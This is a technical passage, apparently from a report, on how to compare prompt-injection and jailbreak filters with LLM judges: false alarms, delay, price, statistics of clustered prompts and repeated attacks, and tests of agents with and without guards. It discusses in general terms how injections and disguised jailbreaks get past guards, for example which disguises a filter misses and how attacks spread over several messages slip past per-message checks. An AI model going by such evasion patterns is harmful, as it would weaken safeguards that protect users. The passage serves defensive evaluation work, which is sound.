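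Hard benign inputs can also reverse a comparison between a filter and a judge. On benign requests in jailbreak wrappers, Waibl and colleagues report a median false-positive rate of 50.4% for specialized filters and 14.2% for general models. How much this costs depends on how common such inputs are. Let h be their share of all benign traffic:

F = h × F_hard + (1 − h) × F_ordinary

This example assumes that the benign prompts in the jailbreak test represent hard inputs, where the false alarm rate is 58.5% for PIGuard and 15.9% for GPT-5.2, and that those in the injection test represent ordinary traffic, where the rates are 0.3% and 2.3%. Let h be the share of benign traffic that is hard. Calculating from the published rates, if h is 1%, the overall false alarm rate is 0.9% for PIGuard and 2.4% for GPT-5.2, and the hard inputs cause two thirds of PIGuard's false alarms. PIGuard raises more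 false alarms than GPT-5.2 once h exceeds about 4.5%. A benchmark made up entirely of hard benign inputs therefore gives little information about the total number of false alarms unless someone has measured h.

### Delay

Specialized filters are usually faster than general models. In BELLS-O, the median general model took about 5 times as long as the median specialized filter on moderation and 37 times as long on jailbreaks. Part of the gap arose because many filters ran on a local graphics processor (GPU), while the general models answered over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialized ones were still about 3 times faster on moderation.

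The gap is even larger in the eBay study. Lan and colleagues measured an average delay of 44 milliseconds for the larger Prompt Guard and 3.89 seconds for GPT-5.5, and one GPT-5.5 call in 20 took more than 6.6 seconds. Again, only the filter ran locally. The study's cascades sent so many inputs to GPT-5.5 that they averaged 3.7 to 3.9 seconds, hardly faster than using GPT-5.5 for everything.

A judge's delay also depends heavily on how much it has to write. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 0.7 seconds on moderation requests in BELLS-O, where it wrote a single digit. It took 5.9 seconds with the long reasoning format used by Le and colleagues, and was the slowest system of all. The networks and prompts also differed between the two studies, but gpt-oss-safeguard took about half a second in both, so the required output is the most likely explanation for Haiku's slowdown.

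Extra thinking time doesn't always help. When Le and colleagues also turned on the judges' internal reasoning, F1 got worse for every model they tried. Hardware can affect speed more than model size does. The smallest Qwen3Guard took 1.0 seconds on a laptop chip, twice as long as the far larger gpt-oss-safeguard took on a fast commercial service.

The cost formula can also include delay. Replacing gpt-oss-safeguard with the Gemini judge adds about one second per message, or 27 hours of total waiting a day at 100,000 messages a day. If 0.1% of messages were attacks, the judge would catch 13 more of them a day, which is about two hours of total waiting for each extra attack caught. This delay would be in addition to the 147 extra false alarms.

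An operator can hide some of the delay by running the guard while the protected model writes its answer and withholding the answer until the verdict arrives. This works for a chatbot, but an agent about to send an email has to wait for the verdict.

### Price

The price gap is largest for web pages, because they are long and providers charge by the token. Chen and colleagues report that their trained detector costs $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models. The detector's figure is the rent for the GPU time it used, while the others are list prices, which include the provider's margin. That difference is too small to explain a gap of 100 to 1,000 times.

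For short messages, whether a filter costs less than a general model depends on the filter's batching and hardware. In BELLS-O, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard cost $0.129 per 1,000 moderation requests when it handled them one at a time, twice as much as the general model gpt-oss-120b at $0.064. When Qwen3Guard processed 512 requests together on a cheaper GPU, its cost fell to $0.004, about a fifteenth of gpt-oss-120b's. Across ten filters, Waibl and colleagues found that this change of setup cut costs by a median factor of 26. List prices for hosted models already reflect the provider's batching, so comparing them with one-at-a-time figures makes local filters look too expensive.

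But a request in a batch has to wait for the whole batch to finish, so a filter can't combine the low price of batching with the short delays measured for single requests. Batching also requires enough traffic. The GPU in the timed tests cost $2.39 an hour, or about $57 a day, even if no messages arrived. GPT-5.2 cost about $1.05 per 1,000 prompts in the attack tests. At these prices, renting the GPU around the clock is cheaper only above roughly 55,000 prompts a day. The smallest encoders run well on a laptop and don't need such a GPU.

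For short messages, these prices are small compared with the cost of errors. If a false alarm costs an operator just 10 cents in lost goodwill or staff time, a 2% false-positive rate costs $2 per 1,000 harmless messages, about twice the price of GPT-5.2. An operator could reasonably choose the more expensive judge if it cut false alarms by more than half. For an agent that reads long pages all day, the judge's price can determine which one to use.

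An assistant can refuse an attack without an extra call, because the operator is already paying for it to read the message. A filter or a judge adds a running cost, which is justified only if it catches enough attacks that the assistant wouldn't have refused.

### When misses matter more

Mariaccia and colleagues considered whether vendors make their filters lenient to avoid false alarms. They argued that missing harmful content is the bigger danger, and that in high-stakes settings it outweighs the inconvenience of an occasional false alarm. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) go further in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* and treat recall as the most important measure. They ranked 14 open filters by recall on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe.

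The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked first with a recall of 84.0%, but it also flagged about 46% of the safe texts (calculated from the published counts). Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a filter that flagged every text would have ranked first with 100%. Some of Qwen3Guard's flags on safe texts may be defensible, because those texts all come from one collection of web text that the team labeled using an automatic toxicity score.

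Qwen3Guard's first place again depends on strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe. In loose mode, recall drops to 46.8% and the filter flags about 7% of the safe texts. Harsh and colleagues consider strict mode justified for safety-critical uses. By the break-even formula, strict mode is justified on their test if a miss is more than 0.9 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss would have to be more than about 1,050 times as harmful.

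High stakes can justify many false alarms, but the harm of a missed attack has to be multiplied by the base rate of attacks. Suppose one input in ten million is an attack that would do as much harm as a million false alarms. The expected harm is then equal to 0.1 false alarms per input. A judge with the Gemini judge's rates would prevent 0.087 of that and add 0.039 false alarms per input, so it would be worth having. A filter that flags 46% of safe texts would do more harm than it prevents, because it would add 0.46 false alarms per input to prevent harm equal to at most 0.1.

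Using a single C_miss for every attack also obscures large differences between attacks. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of the harmful moderation requests and Ministral 3B caught 92.9%, which makes Ministral look safer. But on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, GPT-5.2 missed 1% and Ministral missed 5%. There were only 100 such requests, so the difference could be chance. Still, an operator worried mainly about weapons should give those requests their own term in the formula, with their own base rate, C_miss and detection rate.

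False alarms can also do serious harm. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may have just mixed them, and a filter might block the question because it mentions toxic gas.

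## Counting prompts, tasks, templates or attackers

A filter classifies each text it receives, and most benchmarks count each classification as one case. A chat model tested as an assistant or agent usually gets one result for a whole conversation or task. An attacker may try many times and needs to succeed only once. A filter that flags 30% of harmless texts can therefore stop 69% of harmless tasks, and one that misses 5% of attacks can still let through about half of persistent attackers.

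### From tool outputs to tasks

If a filter flags a share F of harmless texts and a task involves n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of 1%, that is about 10% for a task with 10 checks and 63% for one with 100.

Liu's study of filters inside simulated agents reports results by tool output and by task, so it can be used to test the formula. The clean AgentDojo set contains 339 tool outputs from 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task, and Liu counts a task as stopped if the filter flags any of its outputs. The predictions in the table are calculated from the published rates.

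| Filter | Outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |

The formula works well for both versions of Protect AI's filter but overestimates the damage from the other two. Prompt Guard 1 flags the most outputs of the four but stops fewer tasks than PIGuard or ProtectAI v2.

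One reason is that false alarms can cluster. If an agent calls the same tool three times and the filter reacts to that tool's format, three flags stop only one task. Tasks also differ in length. If half of them had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5. A filter with a 30% false-positive rate would then stop 30% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones. That is 59% overall, compared with 71% if every task had the average length.

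Length can't explain why PIGuard stops fewer tasks than ProtectAI v2, because both were tested on the same 97 tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 outputs in 67 tasks, while PIGuard flagged 100 outputs in 58 (counts recovered from the published rates), so PIGuard's flags are concentrated in fewer tasks. Some of the difference in tasks stopped may be due to chance. Liu resampled whole tasks and got 95% intervals for the share stopped of 60% to 78% for ProtectAI v2 and 51% to 70% for PIGuard.

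A filter and a judge can also flag the same share of outputs but stop different shares of tasks. The filter Sheltron and the Qwen judge both flag 4.4% of the clean τ-bench outputs, but Sheltron stops 6.7% of the tasks and the judge stops 9.0%.

Comparing a filter with an assistant's refusals requires the same conversion. To stop no more harmless tasks than an assistant that declines 2% of them, a filter needs a false-positive rate of about 0.6% per output if each task has 3.5 outputs, and 0.02% if each has 100. This assumes, as Liu does, that one flag ends the whole task. That is true of a system that halts, but it overstates the harm from one that drops the flagged output and lets the agent try another way.

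A planted instruction may appear in several outputs of one task, which gives the filter several chances to catch it. If the filter independently catches each of two injected outputs 70% of the time, it flags at least one of them 91% of the time. But if the agent reads the missed output first, it may obey the instruction before the filter flags the other one. An evaluator who counts any flag in the task as a success would miss this failure.

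### From prompts to attackers

Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and someone sends 14 different ones. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If the filter catches 99%, the chance falls to 13%, and the attacker would need 69 tries to reach 50%. An attack that passes the filter must also work on the protected model. If that model refuses nine in ten of the attacks that pass the 95% filter, the chance that at least one of the 14 succeeds is about 7%.

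Real repeated attempts to inject prompts into chat models are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

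The gap most likely exists because some targets are much harder to beat than others. If half the targets fall to one attempt in ten and the other half never fall, the average success rate for a single attempt is 5%. After 100 attempts on each target, the attacker has beaten nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the success rate is about 50%. If every target had a 5% chance of falling on each attempt, the success rate after 100 attempts would be 99%. The single-attempt rate is 5% in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

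Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from failures. Liu's test used fixed attacks from public collections, so Liu describes the measured detection rates as upper bounds. Once one attacker finds wording that passes, others can copy it, so the successes of a thousand attackers may all come from a single search.

An attacker gains nothing by resending the same text to an encoder, which gives it the same score every time. A chat model that picks its words partly at random might change its verdict. In the moderation test by Waibl and colleagues, accuracy barely varied across five repetitions, mostly run with the randomness turned off, and no system's standard deviation exceeded 0.74 percentage points. They ran the jailbreak test only once, with the providers' default randomness, so the results don't show how often a second try would have worked.

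Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against comparing success rates measured over different numbers of attempts, which they liken to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. One of their examples involves 392 attempts per prompt. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so a method could look far stronger than a rival only because it had more tries.

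They also sampled a model's answers to 100 harmful prompts at different settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts changed a lot. Two setups that look equally safe after one attempt can therefore differ after many.

AI companies don't report a common unit either. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic published injection results at several attempt counts, OpenAI published a single score, and Google published no injection results. The number of attempts also matters for judging safeguards. VentureBeat reports that a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and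 57.1% with them.

An operator who tracks accounts can make repeated attempts much harder. If the operator closes an account after its third flag, the attacker gets three tries instead of 14, and the chance that at least one gets past a filter that catches 95% of attempts drops from 51% to 14%. The unit is then the account, so false alarms must also be counted per account. If the filter's false-positive rate is 1%, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has about an 8% chance of losing the account.

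That 8% would fall unevenly across users, because a filter is more likely to flag some people's ordinary messages. In BELLS-O, LLM Guard flagged 36.4% of the benign requests in less common languages. Someone who writes in such a language would have about a 77% chance of reaching three flags within ten messages, if each message carried the same risk. Attackers can also open new accounts. For indirect injections, counting flags by website would make more sense than counting them by user account, since the attacker is whoever wrote the page.

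### Thousands of prompts from a few requests

The jailbreak test in BELLS-O has 19,049 prompts, but most of them are variations on a much smaller number of requests. Waibl and colleagues built one set, BET, of 9,069 prompts by applying up to 843 combinations of jailbreak techniques to 11 requests, ten harmful and one benign. Their own set of 6,406 prompts comes from 720 requests.

Prompts that make the same request tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, a judge recognizes nine of ten harmful requests in every disguise and the tenth in none. If each request has 800 disguises, the judge catches 7,200 of 8,000 prompts. Treating these prompts as independent gives a detection rate of 90% with a 95% interval of 89.3% to 90.7%. But the test includes only ten different requests, and recognizing nine of them is compatible with a detection rate across requests of anywhere from about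 60% to 98%.

Statisticians call such groups clusters and measure the loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula, which comes from the survey researcher Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of prompts per cluster, and ρ measures how much more alike results are within a cluster than between clusters. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

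Waibl and colleagues report a design effect of about 53 for BET, so its 8,233 harmful prompts give about as much information as 155 independent ones. For their own set, the median design effect is 1.8, so 5,507 harmful prompts are equivalent to about 3,060. Solving the formula for ρ from the published figures gives about 0.06 for BET and 0.10 for the other set, so prompts that share a request are only weakly alike in both. BET loses much more information because it has over 800 prompts per request, while the other set has about nine.

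To get honest intervals, an evaluator can use the clustered standard error from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). With sᵢ for the score of prompt i and s̄ for the average score of all n prompts, it is

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over all pairs of different prompts in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If the results for two prompts are both above average or both below it, the product of their deviations is positive and the interval widens. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the usual standard error remains. The software library *evalci* (2026) provides another method, which draws whole clusters at random many times and measures how much the result varies.

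Waibl and colleagues widened their intervals to account for clustering among prompts. GPT-5.2's detection rate on BET is 94.8%, with an interval of 90.1% to 99.6%, about ten times as wide as it would be if all the prompts were independent. After the adjustment, two of the ten differences they tested among the leading systems on jailbreaks were no longer statistically significant, both of them between general models. Lakera Guard's detection rate was still significantly higher than the general models', but its false-positive rate was also very high.

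Even these wider intervals may be too narrow. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, and BET has only ten harmful clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on small test sets, also finds that the usual intervals can fail when questions are clustered.

BET's 836 benign prompts are a more serious problem because they all wrap the same sentence. This makes them a single cluster, which can't be used to estimate how much the result would change with another sentence, and Waibl and colleagues give no interval for it. Yet BET carries one-third of the weight in each system's average false-positive rate on jailbreaks. Without BET, GPT-5.2's average would rise from 15.9% to about 20%, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model's would fall from 26.3% to about 14%. Prompt Guard 2 would then raise fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, but it would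 still catch only about half as many attacks.

The right way to cluster prompts may also differ between filters and judges. On the set built from 720 requests, grouping prompts by request makes the intervals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 about 1.5 and 1.7 times as wide, but barely changes the intervals for PIGuard and LLM Guard (also calculated). PIGuard's verdicts seem to depend much more on the disguise than on the request itself. It caught every harmful request disguised as a configuration file, but only about 6% of those placed among harmless questions and answers.

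For PIGuard, this set is closer to nine cases, one per group of techniques, than to 5,507. Leaving out the two groups that use harmless questions and answers would raise PIGuard's detection rate from 53.5% to about 67% and lower GPT-5.2's only slightly, from 84.4% to 82%. An interval clustered by request can't measure how much a filter's score depends on which disguises the evaluator picked.

The repetition in Liu's test is harder to see. Its main AgentDojo set lists 585 benign outputs, but the published counts imply that these are 195 outputs, each entered once for each of three attack templates. The copies are identical because Liu labeled an output benign only if it matched the clean version. Under a strict 1% limit on false alarms, a filter can flag at most five of the 585 rows. Flagging two distinct outputs would take six rows, so the threshold depends on the one or two benign outputs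 that the filter scores highest. Liu calculated the confidence intervals for the detection rates by resampling rows rather than tasks, which probably makes them too narrow.

### Large sources and small samples

Pooling data from several sources gives the largest one the most influence. In the eBay study by Lan and colleagues, the BIPIA benchmark supplies 36,075 of the 41,981 attacks. A system that caught 10% of the BIPIA attacks and 90% of the others would have a pooled detection rate of 21%. Giving the three sources of attacks equal weight would raise that to 63%. If one system leads on every source, it also leads on the pooled data, as long as both systems classify every input. If each system leads on at least one source, the largest source may determine which system has the better pooled result.

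The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 2,862 attacks in that study. The sources other than BIPIA supply 5,906 attacks, so its detection rate on them could be anywhere from 0% to 48%, depending on how many of the caught attacks came from them. The BIPIA attacks also repeat many of the same texts. By the counts in Liu's audit, BIPIA has 250 different attack texts, so each would appear about 144 times on average if Lan and colleagues used them all. Lan and colleagues warn that their examples may depend on one another and that small differences between systems shouldn't be treated as established.

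A rate of zero can mislead in a small sample. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) (a different Liu) compared three filters in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, a paper mainly about another kind of defense. Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's filter both had a false-positive rate of 0.00, measured on 20 benign inputs. The highest true rate compatible with no flags in n independent inputs, at 95% confidence, is

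F(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a filter flags none of 20 harmless inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is 13.9%. A filter that blocks one harmless message in eight would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 20. For larger samples of n inputs, the limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that a filter flags less than 0.1% of harmless inputs requires testing about 3,000 of them with no flags.

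Small samples can still reveal large differences. The third filter, from deepset, flagged 6 of the same 20 inputs, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. So deepset's filter probably raises more false alarms than the other two, though the test is too small to show whether theirs are rare enough for practical use.

These bounds apply only to more inputs of the same kind. The programmer Willison (2026) commented on a case in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. By the formula, the success rate of such attempts is probably below 0.05%. Willison pointed out that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and advised against deploying systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage. The attempts may also have been less independent if many people tried the same tricks.

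### Long texts and conversations

When a filter reads a long text in pieces, or windows, its operator usually keeps the highest score. This makes sense because an attack may occupy a single paragraph, and averaging would let an attacker hide it in harmless padding. But false alarms add up across windows. If a filter flags 0.5% of harmless windows and a web page has 20 of them, it flags up to about 10% of harmless pages, and fewer if the windows of a page resemble one another.

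A judge that reads a whole page at once has only one chance to raise a false alarm, while a filter that scores the page in pieces has several. Comparing them at "a 1% false-positive rate" is therefore fair only if the rate is per page for both. The operator should set the filter's threshold using the highest score from each harmless page, and those pages should be as long as the ones in real use.

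Keeping the highest score can also make detection look better than it is. Suppose the filter catches 80% of the windows that contain an injection and flags 5% of harmless ones. On a page with 20 windows, one of them attacked, it would flag the page 92% of the time, but some of those flags would come only from harmless windows. It would also flag 64% of clean pages, a problem that shows up in the false-positive rate but not in the detection rate.

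Whether an attack reaches the filter whole also depends on how the text is cut into windows. Liu ran Sheltron with 1,024-token windows that started every 768 tokens. Neighboring windows therefore shared 256 tokens, and any attack shorter than that appeared whole in at least one window. The 512-token segments that Meta recommends for Prompt Guard can split such an attack unless they overlap too.

Conversations raise a harder problem, because the attack may not be in any single message. Someone might ask when a colleague usually leaves work, later how families share their locations by phone, and then how to turn off the notification that sharing is on. Together the questions suggest that the person wants to track the colleague secretly, but each one is ordinary, so a filter that checks one message at a time has nothing to flag. BELLS-O doesn't include attacks spread over several messages, so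 its rankings don't show which kind of system handles them better.

An evaluator who wants to include such conversations has to decide what counts as one case. Labeling every message as an attack would penalize a filter for correctly passing the question about leaving work. Labeling the conversation as a whole avoids this, but then a flag on the last message counts as a success even if the chatbot has already given away everything useful. A better measure would count a detection only if the flag comes before the first harmful answer.

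False alarms should also be counted per conversation. If a system checks each of 20 messages with a false-positive rate of 1%, up to 18% of harmless conversations will contain a false alarm. A judge that rereads the whole conversation after each message could notice the pattern in the questions about the colleague, but it would have to read 210 messages in total instead of 20. Prompt Guard couldn't do this for a long conversation, because it can read only 512 tokens at a time.

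## What a fair comparison requires

A researcher may compare a filter with a chat model to learn which is better at telling attacks from harmless text. A company that already runs a chat model needs to know how many attacks would still succeed if it added a filter, and how many of its users' tasks would fail as a result. These two questions need separate experiments, and the filter that does best in one may not do best in the other.

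### Which component classifies better

In a fair comparison, the evaluator starts with a written definition of an attack and uses it to label the test inputs. The evaluator can put the same definition in a judge's prompt, or in the policy for a filter that accepts one, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. An encoder's definition is fixed by its training, so the evaluator can use the definition from the encoder's makers for the whole test. In a test of Prompt Guard 2, for example, both the labels and the judge's prompt would use Meta's definition. In the injection test by Waibl and colleagues, the definitions didn't match, because the labels were about injection and the judge's prompt was about harm.

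Neither the filter nor the chat model should have been trained on the test inputs, which is easiest to ensure with attacks newer than both systems' training data. But a recent attack isn't necessarily a new kind of attack. The 3,761 distinct injections that Chen and colleagues dated to the third quarter of 2026 added only 19 combinations of attack type, position and goal to the 595 already on record. Results on new combinations should be reported separately, even if there are few such combinations.

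The evaluator then sets each system's threshold on separate, real benign traffic, so that all systems have the same false-positive rate before the test begins. However, some real traffic isn't benign. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 ordinary messages and wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The ten highest-scoring messages determine the threshold. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, all ten could be attacks, and the threshold would be far too high. Someone has to read the top-scoring messages first and remove any attacks.

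In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues used calibration pairs to set a stricter threshold in advance for each text format, in addition to the detector's usual threshold. On the test pages, these stricter thresholds gave false-positive rates of 0.83%, 0.88% and 1.24%. On Markdown, the stricter threshold lowers the detection rate from about 94% to about 84%. Claude Opus 5.5, which has the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, detects about 77% of the attacks there and flags 3.8% of the clean pages. (The detection rates are calculated from the published scores.) A lenient threshold therefore doesn't explain the detector's lead on these pages, though its training on similar pages may.

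A filter's makers may have gone through dozens of training runs, so an evaluator should try more than one prompt for the judge. The evaluator can write several, choose one using separate data, and report the results for all of them. The evaluator should also run each judge several times. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 don't accept a temperature setting, so an evaluator can't use it to reduce their randomness.

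### Comparing verdicts text by text

Since both systems judge the same texts, the evaluator can compare their results on each text as well as their totals. If a filter catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and a judge catches 880, the totals don't show how many of the same attacks both systems missed.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the attack | 870 | 800 |
| Only the filter catches it | 30 | 100 |
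| Only the judge catches it | 10 | 80 |
| Neither catches it | 90 | 20 |

McNemar's test ignores the attacks on which the systems agree. If the two were equally good, each would win about half of the disagreements, as in a series of coin tosses. With b for the attacks that only the filter catches and c for those that only the judge catches, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If two systems are equally good, the statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. It is 400/40 = 10 for the first pattern and 400/180 = 2.2 for the second, so the same gap of 20 attacks is strong evidence in the first case and weak evidence in the second. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. The evaluator should run the test separately on attacks and on benign inputs.

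Pairing also reduces the number of attacks needed. An evaluator needs roughly 800 attacks that both systems judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the first pattern. With a separate sample for each system, the evaluator would need about 3,800 attacks per system.

Published totals are sometimes enough to show whether two filters differ significantly. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, from Unit 42, a research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compared the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. On 123 jailbreaks, Platform 2's input filter blocked 112 and Platform 3's blocked 114. The test statistic is the squared difference between the totals divided by the number of prompts on which the filters disagreed. They disagreed on at least two jailbreaks, so the statistic is at most 2²/2 = 2, which is too small to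 be significant. On 1,000 benign prompts, Platform 2 blocked 6 and Platform 3 blocked 131, of which 95 were math questions. The filters disagreed on at most 137 of these prompts, so the statistic is at least 125²/137 ≈ 114, which is significant. At the settings Unit 42 used, the strictest available, Platform 2 clearly had the better filter.

McNemar's test assumes that the texts are independent, and disguised copies of one request are not. A crude but safe remedy is to count how many sources each system wins, instead of how many texts. If there are five sources and the systems are equally good, the chance that one of them wins all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so this test can never reach the usual 5% significance level with five sources, even if each supplies thousands of prompts. Confidence intervals for the detection rates should also account for clustering by source.

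### How much a guard adds

The company's question requires at least four versions of the same system, which experimenters call arms:

- the chat model alone
- the chat model with the filter
- the chat model with another chat model as judge
- the chat model judging its own input, in a separate call before it acts.

The self-judging arm separates the value of an extra check from that of specialized training. If self-judging prevents as many attacks as the filter, the company may not need a filter. Self-judging could do well in this comparison, because the agents in BrowseSafe++ had flagged about three quarters of the injections they followed.

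Each arm of the comparison runs the same tasks, once with an attack and once without. The evaluator counts both the attacks that succeed and the harmless tasks that the system completes, because a system that can complete few tasks of any kind will also carry out few attacks. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in under 1% of cases, the lowest rate of ten models, but it completed only 25% of the harmless tasks. A guard that breaks the agent would produce similar figures. To rank guards fairly, the evaluator should first adjust them so that each causes the agent to fail about the same number of harmless tasks.

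The attacks that remain are those the guard misses and the model also obeys:

P(success with guard) = P(model obeys) × P(guard misses | model obeys)

The last factor is the guard's miss rate on dangerous attacks only, which can be very different from its overall miss rate. Suppose a chat model resists 900 of 1,000 attacks and obeys the other 100.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 900 that the model resists | 900 | 520 |
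| Caught among the 100 that the model obeys | 50 | 80 |
| Caught in total | 950 | 600 |
| Attacks that still succeed | 50 | 20 |

Filter A scores 95% on a classification test, and filter B scores 60%. But filter A leaves 50 successful attacks, while filter B leaves 20, because 900 of filter A's catches are attacks that would have failed anyway. Those catches could still alert the operator to an attacker, or protect a weaker model that the company might use later, but they don't reduce the number of successful attacks on the current model.

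If filter A's misses had been a random sample of all the attacks, only 5 would have succeeded. In practice, the attacks a guard misses may well be the same ones that succeed against the model. An injection that reads like an ordinary part of the page could get past both. The detector in BrowseSafe++ blocked 94.5% of the attacked pages but prevented only about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so it behaved somewhat like filter A.

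The number of attacks a guard catches inside a working system depends partly on what the chat model refuses, so it shouldn't be read as the guard's detection rate. When Unit 42 tested three platforms with the input filters off and only the output filters on, the output filters caught 2, 1 and 0 of the 123 jailbreaks. But the chat model, which was the same on all three platforms, had refused many of the requests itself, and a refusal contains nothing for an output filter to catch. To find out how well the output filters classify, an evaluator would have to give them harmful answers directly.

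### Measurements with and without a guard

Debenedetti and colleagues also ran an early experiment of this kind, with GPT-4o as the agent. Protect AI's filter checked every tool output, and the whole task stopped at the first flag. The agent alone completed 50% of attacked tasks as the user wanted and without harmful side effects. With the filter, that fell to 21%. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the drop to false positives, and Liu's later finding that the same filter would stop 69% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks supports this. But some of the drop occurred because stopping a task counts as a failure even when the flag is correct. A filter that only removed the suspicious text would probably have scored better.

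Two defenses that don't classify anything did better on the same measure. Repeating the user's request after every tool call raised the figure to 67%. Having the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted text raised it to 56%, and attacks then succeeded only 7.5% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that repeating the request would hold up against attackers who expect it, and choosing tools in advance doesn't help when the user's task and the attack need the same ones. Still, a company considering a filter should include an inexpensive change like one of these in its comparison.

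A comparison also depends on where the guard is placed in the agent's workflow. *StepGuard* (2026) also tests its guard in AgentDojo, but the guard checks each action before the agent carries it out. The paper also uses AgentDyn, a benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a guard that blocks every outside instruction will make the agent fail harmless tasks.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the four-arm comparison. Meta's system combines Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck, a language model that audits whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the AgentDojo results.

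| Arm | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.6% |
| With Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% |
| With AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| With both | 1.75% |

Prompt Guard 2 lowers the attack success rate by 10.1 percentage points when it is the only guard, and by 1.15 points when AlignmentCheck is already in use. The reduction is thus almost nine times as large for a company that doesn't use AlignmentCheck. With both guards, the agent's task completion fell to 42.7%, which The Daily Pac calls a modest drop.

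*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5% of the attacks in a private dataset at a 1% false-positive rate. On AgentDojo, by the figures above, it prevented 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The same summary gives an attack success rate of 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo, while the figure above is 7.5%. The two rates presumably come from different experiments, so a success rate with a guard is hard to use without the rate for the model alone from the same run.

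Chen and colleagues came closest to keeping the conditions equal. They tested the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent with and without their detector, using the same 1,024 tasks, sandbox and conditions for success. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page and continued. Successful attacks fell from 41 without the detector to 14 with it. At most 55 tasks could have had different outcomes in the two arms, so McNemar's statistic is at least 27²/55, or about 13.3, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop.

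The detector also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed on clean pages from 97.85% to 91.21%, a loss of 68 tasks. It flagged about 71 clean pages, so nearly every false alarm may have led to a failed task, even though the agent was free to continue. (These counts are calculated from the published rates.) With equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, the detector prevented 27 attacks but lost 68 harmless tasks. If attacks were rare, it would lose far more harmless tasks for each attack it prevented.

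### What AI companies publish

Developers can measure their own models with and without safeguards, and Anthropic did so for browser agents in late 2025. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Alone | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
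| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each figure comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the drop in Opus 4.5's attack success rate from 8.0% to 7.6% with the older safeguards could easily be chance. A customer with Sonnet 4.5 would have gained more by switching to Opus 4.5 without safeguards than by adding the older ones. The improved safeguards cut attack success by 80% to 86% for every model. But "safeguards" may cover several components, so the results don't show how much a filter contributes. The chart also leaves out harmless tasks, so it can't show whether the improvement came from better detection or more blocking.

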